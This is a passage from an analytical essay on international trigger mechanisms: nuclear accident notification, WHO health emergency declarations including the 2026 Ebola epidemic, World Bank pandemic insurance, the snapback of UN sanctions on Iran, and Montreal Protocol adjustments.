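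The best argument for the trigger is that a government can't keep a large release secret. Radiation crosses borders, and a neighbour can measure it without anyone's permission. Few other triggers leave evidence in a neighbour's air, and progress inside an AI laboratory certainly doesn't. Once Sweden had its readings, the Soviet denial lasted less than a day. In 2017, scientists used only air filters and weather records to work out the region a release came from and the probable type of plant. The convention's drafters saw the value of this check. Article 8 lets a non-nuclear state that borders a nuclear state outside the convention ask the IAEA to study a monitoring system.

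But a neighbour's detector works only once the material has arrived, and notification is meant to give people time before that. The alarm at Forsmark sounded more than two days after the explosion. The Milan laboratory raised its alert after the cloud had reached Romania, partly because most European laboratories change their air filters once a week. If a reactor is overheating but has not yet leaked, a neighbour has nothing to measure, so the warning that could give people the most time depends entirely on the state that has the accident.

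Detection also puts only limited pressure on a government to report an accident. A state that reports one risks lost trade and public anger, as Brazil found, while its neighbours bear much of the risk if it stays silent. Detection should change that calculation only if others can prove where the release came from. In 2017 it was clear within days that somebody had released ruthenium, but nobody could trace it conclusively to one building, so Russia faced few consequences for denying it was the source.

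For the same reason, adding a penalty to the convention would probably not have changed the outcome in 2017. Imposing a penalty requires proof, and the proof was inside a site that foreign inspectors had no right to enter. A right of inspection would have helped more, but the Soviet Union might not have accepted one in 1986, and other nuclear powers might have stayed out too. The convention required little of its parties, which probably explains why so many joined so quickly.

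## Health emergencies declared by the World Health Organization

Under the Early Notification Convention, a government that has a nuclear accident judges for itself whether it must report the accident. The International Health Regulations, which cover disease outbreaks, add a decision-maker whom the government does not control. A state must report a worrying outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, whose Director-General then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The state can object but cannot veto the declaration. However, most of what follows a declaration is advice.

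WHO's members wrote the current Regulations in 2005, two years after the respiratory disease SARS spread from southern China. China had been slow to report it. The Regulations cover any event that might spread disease across borders, whatever its cause, while the previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They needed no ratification because WHO regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline. They now have 197 parties.

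### Four questions for a government

Each state runs an office, called a National Focal Point, that WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a possible emergency, they apply a test set out in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases skip the test because even a single case is always notifiable: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events, the officials answer four questions:

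1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when officials assess the event, not when the first case occurs, so a state that does not look for outbreaks can fail to detect one without breaching the deadline. To address this, the Regulations also require states to maintain laboratories and surveillance continuously, which many poorer states struggle to afford.

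The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows how the test works. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-east, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). Nobody had identified the disease yet, but Annex 2 does not require a diagnosis. The deaths were serious and the cause was unexplained, so the answers to the first two questions were arguably already yes. The answer to the third was probably yes too, since miners and traders constantly pass through the area and the province borders Uganda and South Sudan.

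Confirmation took another ten days. A provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola machine and found nothing, because the machine cannot detect the Bundibugyo species of the virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 15 May. The Congolese government declared an outbreak that day, and Uganda confirmed a case in a man who had come from Congo. When WHO published its first bulletin, it already knew the main facts but was still following up with both governments on the official notification.

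Officials apply Annex 2 fairly consistently when an event is clearly dangerous. In 2009 researchers led by Thomas Haustein sent descriptions of ten invented events to the focal points of 193 states, and about three-quarters replied. A majority thought that six of the events were notifiable, with a median agreement of 80%. Officials were almost evenly divided on the other four, with a median agreement of 55%. An expert panel judged the same events. A median of 82% of officials agreed with the panel about events it considered notifiable, but only 51% about those it did not.

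The test therefore produces more false alarms than missed events, which is reasonable for a confidential notice that WHO can check with little effort. But the officials were answering a questionnaire, and the study could not measure whether they would answer differently when a real notification might reduce their country's tourism and exports.

### Reports from doctors, journalists and neighbours

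Under Article 9 of the Regulations, WHO can use reports from any source without waiting for a government to notify it, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them before it acts. The state then has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. If the state refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. States must also report, as far as practicable, infected travellers or contaminated goods that reveal an outbreak elsewhere.

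WHO first learned of Covid-19 through unofficial channels. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and its scanning system picked up a report on ProMED, a mailing list about outbreaks. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January. Doctors and journalists can alert WHO to a disease before it crosses a border, whereas a radiation monitor in a neighbouring country can detect a release only after the radiation has crossed.

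These reports make outbreaks harder to conceal, but governments still have a reason to conceal them. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus, and their government told WHO. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, which gave other governments a reason to hesitate before reporting a dangerous variant.

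### The Director-General's decision

The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an "extraordinary event" that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. They set no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. When deciding whether an event qualifies, the Director-General must consider information from the affected state, the Annex 2 test, the scientific evidence, the risks to health and international traffic, and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whom the Director-General selects.

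If the Director-General thinks there is an emergency, he consults the affected state. If he and the state agree, he asks the committee which measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General makes the final decision. A disagreement therefore delays the declaration by a few days at most, unlike the engineers' deadlock in the treaty between Upland and Lowland.

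On 17 May 2026, two days after the laboratory result, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the Ebola epidemic a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested the real epidemic was much larger, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this virus. Two infected travellers had reached Kampala, Uganda's capital. Controlling the outbreak would also require international help.

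Tedros was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee, as he acknowledged three days later (WHO, 2026). He said he had acted under Article 12 after consulting both health ministers. The article lets him consult the committee after he and the affected states agree, but it also lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider. The committee met on 19 May and supported the decision, so nobody had much reason to dispute the procedure.

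The early declaration did not contain the epidemic in Congo. By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Worsening insecurity was the main obstacle to the response. The next day Tedros determined that the epidemic was still a PHEIC. Uganda did far better, with no new cases between 16 July and the committee's August meeting, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Both countries received the alert at the same time, so the difference probably has more to do with security and the size of each outbreak.

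### Early, late and divided

The WHO has made very different decisions under the same definition. The table leaves out the declarations on swine flu in 2009, polio in 2014 and Zika in 2016.

| Outbreak | PHEIC declared | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | Guinea's outbreak had been public since March |
| Ebola, Congo | 17 July 2019 | The committee had advised against it three times |
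| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | The committee had split a week earlier |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | Most committee members opposed it |
| Mpox, after a new strain spread in Africa | 14 August 2024 | The committee supported it |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | The committee had not yet met |

The 2014 declaration came after almost 1,000 deaths, in an epidemic that eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Senior WHO officials had discussed declaring an emergency in early June, according to internal emails obtained by the Associated Press. Although the affected governments could not veto a declaration, the officials worried that it could anger them, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca.

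The committee first met about Covid-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost equally on whether to declare an emergency. Some members thought there were too few cases outside China. When they met again on 30 January, 18 other countries had reported 82 cases between them, and nearly all the members supported a declaration. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. It also found that most governments wasted February waiting to see what would happen. Their inaction that month mattered more than the delay in the declaration.

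In 2022 nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Tedros declared one anyway. Müller and Behrendt, two legal scholars critical of WHO's expanded powers, object in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* that he did so after only five deaths and that the definition of an emergency contains no clear threshold for severity. They are right about the definition. But a threshold based on deaths would have made it harder to act in May 2026, when officials did not know how many people the virus had killed.

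A PHEIC is also all-or-nothing, which gives a cautious Director-General a reason to wait. After the 2014 epidemic, a review panel proposed an intermediate level. When states amended the Regulations in 2024, they rejected a similar proposal for an "early action alert" and added a level above the PHEIC instead.

### Advice that governments can decline

A declaration obliges the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". The recommendations expire after three months unless he renews them. States were willing to let an international official declare an emergency partly because that official would not gain control of their borders. Article 43 allows states to impose stricter measures of their own if they have scientific grounds. A state that significantly interferes with international traffic, for example by refusing entry to travellers,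 has a binding duty to send WHO its reasons.

Governments often disregard WHO's travel recommendations and their duty to report their own restrictions. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare searched for the travel rules that each party to the International Health Regulations adopted during the West African Ebola epidemic. WHO had advised against general travel bans, but 58 countries, about 30% of the parties, exceeded or disregarded its recommendations. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission, and the other 15 imposed quarantine, medical certificates or similar conditions. By early February 2020, WHO knew of 72 states with travel restrictions over Covid-19, but only about a third of them had officially reported their measures.

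Some of these governments may have judged the risk better than WHO did. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020 and kept deaths very low until it had vaccinated most of its population. Binding advice would have made such a choice unlawful, but it would also have protected countries like South Africa from restrictions that punished them for reporting. In 2026 WHO again advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), but still could not stop governments from doing so.

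Once WHO declares an emergency, it may share information that it would otherwise have to keep confidential, and under the 2024 amendments it must work to remove barriers to vaccines and other medical products. States must then help one another and WHO on request, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources", so a reluctant government can easily justify refusing.

### The pandemic emergency

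The level above a PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency, has existed since 19 September 2025. The Director-General can declare one only if a PHEIC involves a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely within and between several states, exceeded the capacity of their health systems, and caused substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk of each is enough. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies. The Director-General can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed. In May 2026 Tedros found that the Ebola epidemic did not meet the definition.

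Like the Regulations themselves, these amendments bind every state that does not reject them in time. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political objections, mainly about sovereignty. WHO's members had earlier shortened the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to ten, which was meant to prevent rejections but may have caused some of these.

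A state that rejected the amendments has not accepted the new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". But every pandemic emergency is also a public health emergency of international concern, so the older rules still apply to that state. Müller and Behrendt point out that the amendments attach no extra legal consequences to the new level. The extra consequences are in a separate treaty that is not yet in force.

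### An agreement waiting for its annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under one of its central provisions, if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. The manufacturer must donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices. In return, manufacturers gain access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

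The states left the details of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they have not finished. States cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The manufacturer's duty therefore takes effect only after states adopt the annex, sixty of them ratify the agreement, the manufacturer signs a contract, and the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency.

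The negotiators missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The Assembly gave them another year and could hold a special session if they finish early, but diplomats thought that unlikely (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). On 13 November, member states recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

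The main dispute is over what companies must promise before they get access to a pathogen. African states propose that countries or regional centres keep the samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with them and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The European Union's proposal also involves binding contracts, Buder explains, but differs on where the data would be held and when a company's obligations would begin. States also disagree on whether to write complete standard contracts into the annex or only minimum terms for WHO to negotiate later. Complete contracts would leave less to argue about during a pandemic, but they make the annex harder to agree on now.

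A more basic objection is that access to pathogens may give states little bargaining power. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a company can often obtain the same virus or sequence elsewhere, and that proving which sequence it used may be impractical. Love would attach the obligations to the authorisation and sale of the finished product, which governments already control. According to Cullinan, Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share more readily when they can see what they get in return.

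In theory, Love's alternative would be easier to enforce, since a company cannot sell a vaccine in secret. But to secure doses for other countries, a government would have to threaten to withhold the vaccine from its own population, and few companies would believe that threat during a pandemic.

The negotiators are also still defining which pathogens the annex will cover. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a September draft limits them to those that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. The draft leaves open whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own system.

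### Influenza contracts signed in advance

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia, which had many cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratories. It complained that foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2011.

WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework relies on binding contracts, although it is not a treaty. A company that wants pandemic influenza material from WHO's laboratory network must first sign one of these contracts. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments that includes donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine production to WHO and reserving at least 10% for WHO to buy at an affordable price. WHO has estimated that the contracts would secure more than 400 million doses.

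Before the 2011 framework, several rich European countries had similar "sleeping contracts" for influenza vaccine, which took effect when WHO declared a pandemic in June 2009. These countries received their doses months before most poor countries, which depended on donations. The framework gives WHO its own advance claim on vaccine.

No influenza pandemic has occurred since then, so the new contracts are untested. Their advantage over the Pandemic Agreement is that the companies have already signed, so WHO does not have to persuade them while governments compete for doses. But a contract with a manufacturer does not bind the country where its factory is. In 2021 India restricted exports of Covid-19 vaccine during a severe wave of infections, and the international programme for poorer countries lost much of its expected supply.

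### Insurance that paid late or not at all

The World Bank tried to remove discretion from the trigger. In 2017 it launched an insurance scheme for poor countries as part of its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Investors bought $320 million of bonds, and further contracts raised the total cover to $425 million. They received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met a list of numerical conditions. A specialist firm checked the figures. A PHEIC declaration did not activate payment.

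For Ebola, the conditions for an insurance payout included at least 250 deaths in one country and at least 20 in another. The epidemic that began in Congo in 2018 killed 2,287 people, but only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate cash fund within the facility had more flexible rules and provided about $60 million.

The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme could not pay out for a coronavirus until twelve weeks after the outbreak began. Deaths also had to reach set levels in more than one country, and cases had to be growing fast enough in the countries the scheme covered. On 9 April 2020, ten weeks after WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency, the firm that checked these conditions reported that the outbreak had not met the one for growth. About a week later, when the virus had killed more than 100,000 people, the firm confirmed that all the conditions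 had been met. The Bank then distributed about $196 million among 64 countries.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had criticised the design in 2019 because money does the most good early in an outbreak, before many people have died. The conditions existed because investors needed a risk they could price, and death counts in two countries are harder to manipulate than an official's opinion. When the figures finally met the conditions, no government or investor could block the payment. But the requirement for deaths in a second country excluded a large epidemic that health workers had mostly contained in one country. The Bank abandoned plans for a second version of the insurance and closed the facility in 2021.

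## Iran sanctions that return unless the Security Council votes

UN sanctions on Iran were set to return 30 days after a state complained that Iran had broken its nuclear deal, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A global health emergency, by contrast, begins only if WHO's Director-General declares one. The sanctions returned in September 2025 despite opposition from Russia and China, either of which could have vetoed new sanctions.

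A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which imposed sanctions. It wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations but also material for bombs.

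In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. The American ambassador to the UN said it would cut Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two-thirds and its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. The IAEA would inspect Iran's sites, and the UN would lift its sanctions. But if Iran later broke the limits, restoring those sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. To solve this, the negotiators created a mechanism called snapback.

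### How snapback works

The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015 and lifted the sanctions in January 2016, after Iran had taken the first steps. Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the resolution set out how the sanctions could return (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Paragraph 10 encourages the participants in the deal to settle complaints through the deal's own procedures. Under paragraph 11, a participant state can notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted a resolution after ten days, the Council's president must submit one. If the Council does not adopt a resolution to continue the relief, paragraph 12 restores the six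 old resolutions from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Paragraph 13 lets the complaining state stop the process by reporting that the issue is resolved.

Because the Council votes on whether to continue relief, a veto has the opposite of its usual effect.

| What happens in the Council | Ordinary vote to impose sanctions | Snapback vote to continue relief |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine members vote in favour and nobody vetoes | Sanctions begin | Relief continues |
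| A permanent member vetoes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members vote in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Nobody holds a vote | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The rule resembles the one that let Lowland's engineer activate Upland's duty by refusing to agree that there was no emergency. The Council also did not need to negotiate new sanctions against Iran, because paragraph 12 brought back resolutions it had already adopted. Any agreement that copied this design, on AI or any other subject, would need duties written just as completely in advance.

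Snapback makes violations less likely to be missed, but it also makes false alarms more likely. The complaining state only has to believe that Iran is in serious breach, and the Council doesn't have to agree. A permanent member could restore the sanctions on its own by making the complaint and then vetoing the resolution to continue sanctions relief.

The main restraint on a hasty complaint was that it would probably destroy the deal. Paragraph 13 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of any of the sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Snapback also restored all the old resolutions at once, so a state could not use it to impose a small penalty for a minor breach.

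The power to complain had a time limit too. Under paragraph 8, Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. The old sanctions would then end permanently, and the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. Paragraph 9 cancelled this expiry if the sanctions had already returned. Since the process took 30 days, a state that wanted to use snapback had to notify the Council by about mid-September 2025. The limit probably made the mechanism easier for Iran to accept, but a state could lose its leverage by giving negotiations more time.

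### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. From July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. In August 2020 the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend restrictions on arms sales to Iran. Later that month, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments under the deal.

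The other parties to the deal replied that the United States had given up the right to use snapback. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) explains that the wording was ambiguous. Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the United States by name as a participant, and the deal has no withdrawal clause. But the list may only record who was taking part in 2015, and the resolution doesn't address a country that later stops participating.

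Indonesia's ambassador, who was president of the Council that month, wrote that Pompeo's letter had no legal effect. Nobody called a vote on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. On 19 September Pompeo announced that the sanctions had returned anyway. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote the same day that most Council members did not regard the letter as a valid notification, and that he could not act on it because of the uncertainty. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the American claim.

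If the notice was valid, the sanctions returned once 30 days had passed without a vote. But someone still has to decide whether an automatic rule has been triggered, and Resolution 2231 did not say who. The Council could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, the Congressional Research Service notes, but it did not.

### The European notice in 2025

By 2025 Iran had clearly exceeded the limits. The deal allowed it 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%. The IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% suitable for weapons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

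France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August. According to *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025), they accused Iran of exceeding the limits on enriched uranium, heavy water and centrifuges since 2019, restricting inspections, and abandoning an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access. They also offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its highly enriched uranium.

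Iran responded in part on 9 September, when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed an arrangement with the IAEA in Cairo to restart cooperation. Davenport (2025) reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that the Europeans considered it insufficient because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. Araghchi said that France had made progress with him on an extension but could not get American approval.

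South Korea, as the Council's president, had introduced the required resolution on 8 September. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed to extend Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026, which would have allowed more time for talks. The vote was again four in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. Some accounts give the date as 27 September because it was still that evening in New York.

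Each resolution received only four of the nine votes it needed, so neither failed because of a veto. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because in an ordinary vote on new sanctions, the nine members who opposed relief could have supplied enough votes, but Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed the sanctions.

### Was the European notice valid?

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the notice of 28 August was invalid. If so, paragraph 8 ended Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions no longer exist. If the notice was valid, the sanctions had already returned by that date, and paragraph 9 prevented the resolution from expiring.

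Their procedural objection concerns the steps that the deal itself sets out for a complaint:

1. The Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit, has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers then have another 15 days.
3. A three-member Advisory Board can give a non-binding opinion within 15 days, either alongside the ministers' review or instead of it.
4. The Commission has five days to consider that opinion.

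The complaining state can go to the Security Council only after these steps. In *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, Polyanskiy (2025) set out Russia's view that the three European governments had never completed them. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and that their efforts had failed. In *UN Sanctions on Iran*, Sedehi finds that the Joint Commission never convened to hear the complaint. He adds that the Europeans had once made the same argument against Iran, when it reduced its commitments without exhausting the procedure.

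The wording of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, while paragraph 11 requires the Council to vote once a participant sends a notice. Russia also argued that the procedure had gaps which the participants first had to fill by consensus. But Iran, Russia and China were all participants, so requiring consensus would have let any of them block a complaint indefinitely, restoring the veto that snapback was meant to take from Russia and China and giving one to Iran. The objection is more persuasive as a criticism of how little the Europeans did to pursue the procedure after 2020.

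The other main objection is that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. Russia points out in its note that they went along with American sanctions after 2018 and kept sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023. It cites an International Court of Justice opinion on Namibia for the principle that a party cannot disown its obligations and keep its rights. Iran adds that it exceeded the limits only after the United States had left and a year of complaints had achieved nothing.

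Unlike the United States in 2020, the Europeans had never left the deal, and they justified keeping their sanctions in 2023 by pointing to Iran's breaches. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected the argument that a claim should be dismissed at an early stage because the claimant lacks "clean hands", although it has not ruled out the argument at a later stage. Resolution 2231 also doesn't require a complaining state to have complied perfectly. Such a requirement would have left few states able to complain once the deal began to break down. Without it, though, a state can help cause a breach and then punish the state that committed it, which is Iran's main grievance.

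No court has settled the dispute. The UN's website lists the sanctions as restored, and Russia has asked the UN to remove the announcement. In 2020, by contrast, the Secretary-General declined to act on the American notice. Snapback was therefore more effective when the complaint came from states that most of the Council still accepted as participants.

Another weakness, which Russia points out in its note, is that Resolution 2231 has no procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time. The Council can lift them with a new resolution, but the United States, Britain or France could veto it. Iran therefore cannot end the sanctions merely by returning to compliance.

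### Sanctions without a working committee

The restored resolutions prohibit enrichment, ban arms sales to Iran, restrict missile and nuclear technology, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. They also authorise states to inspect cargo. Takeyh (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of UN Sanctions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, considers the resolutions more important for security than for the economy, which American sanctions had already damaged. He also doubts that anyone will inspect the cargo. China was already buying about 90% of Iran's oil exports, at a discount.

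The European Union restored its own broader sanctions within days, but enforcement at the UN has been much weaker. The Council oversees the sanctions through the 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee and it decides by consensus, so either Russia or China can block any of its decisions. In April 2026 they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the panel of experts that investigates violations, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The committee also lacked a chair.

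Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing the sanctions, because permanent members cannot veto procedural votes. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) records that Russia challenged the agenda in March, June and July 2026 and lost by eleven votes to two each time, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

The panel of experts was easier to stop than the sanctions because snapback revived it for only one year. The Council never approved its members. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed extending the panel for another year. Eleven Council members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel's mandate ended on 26 September before it had done any work. The committee has no fixed term, so it still formally exists.

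The sanctions could therefore return without a Council vote, but enforcing them still required further decisions. The drafters could have partly solved this problem by giving the panel a mandate that lasted until the Council voted to end it, and by letting the Secretary-General appoint its members.

Without a panel, the UN has no independent body to investigate accusations such as the American claim, reported by VOA, that Russia gave Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. France has said it will study how to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments created after Russia ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in 2024.

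### Inspections and Iran's uranium

Iran announced that it would suspend the Cairo arrangement when the sanctions returned, but said it would remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to accept inspections. It kept inspectors away from the bombed sites but allowed some visits elsewhere. Those visits stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By early June, inspectors had carried out only one more inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

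A temporary agreement between Iran and the United States on 17 June raised hopes that inspections would resume. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said it gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Fighting resumed within weeks. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any further action.

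In November the IAEA reported that it had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The agency still could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, had said in September that the strikes made safe access "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that he said in November that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim. The Western governments cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained.

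As a legal mechanism, snapback worked as its designers intended in 2025, restoring the sanctions on schedule even though two permanent members objected. Its effect on Iran's nuclear programme is much harder to establish. The bombing in June 2025 had already destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so any reduction in enrichment since then is poor evidence that the sanctions worked. Snapback is also not the only reason inspections were lost. The loss began after the first attacks and became almost complete after the second.

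The clearest sign that snapback influenced Iran comes from the 30 days before the sanctions returned. Iran agreed to the Cairo arrangement while the Europeans could still withdraw their complaint, and suspended it once they no longer could. Takeyh thinks concern about snapback partly explains why Iran was willing to deal with the IAEA, although Iran also feared further attacks. But Iran had enriched uranium to 60% for several years despite the same threat. The Europeans had been reluctant to use snapback during that time because it would probably have ended the deal they were trying to save.

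## Scientific review under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer can set stricter limits when scientists learn more, whereas snapback could only restore sanctions that the Security Council had already adopted. The new limits bind every party without another ratification, even a party that voted against them.

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift upwards and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had established what caused this "ozone hole".

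The Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It entered into force on 1 January 1989. Industrialised countries had to hold their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. They also had to freeze their consumption of three halons, which are used to fight fires. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records.

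The 50% cut, much like snapback, would take effect by default. The original clause, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), applied the cut unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise in the light of expert assessments. Governments that disliked the cut never tried to gather the votes to stop it, because the parties soon replaced the clause with a stricter one.

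### How the parties change the limits

Article 6 requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. One panel now covers the science of ozone, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third technology and economics. Many members of the technology panel work for companies that make or use the chemicals. They know what is feasible in a factory, but their employers may have a commercial interest in the panel's findings.

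Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out how the parties can act on the panels' reports:

1. The Protocol's secretariat sends any proposed change, called an adjustment, to all the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote.
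4. The UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the adjustment normally binds all of them six months later.

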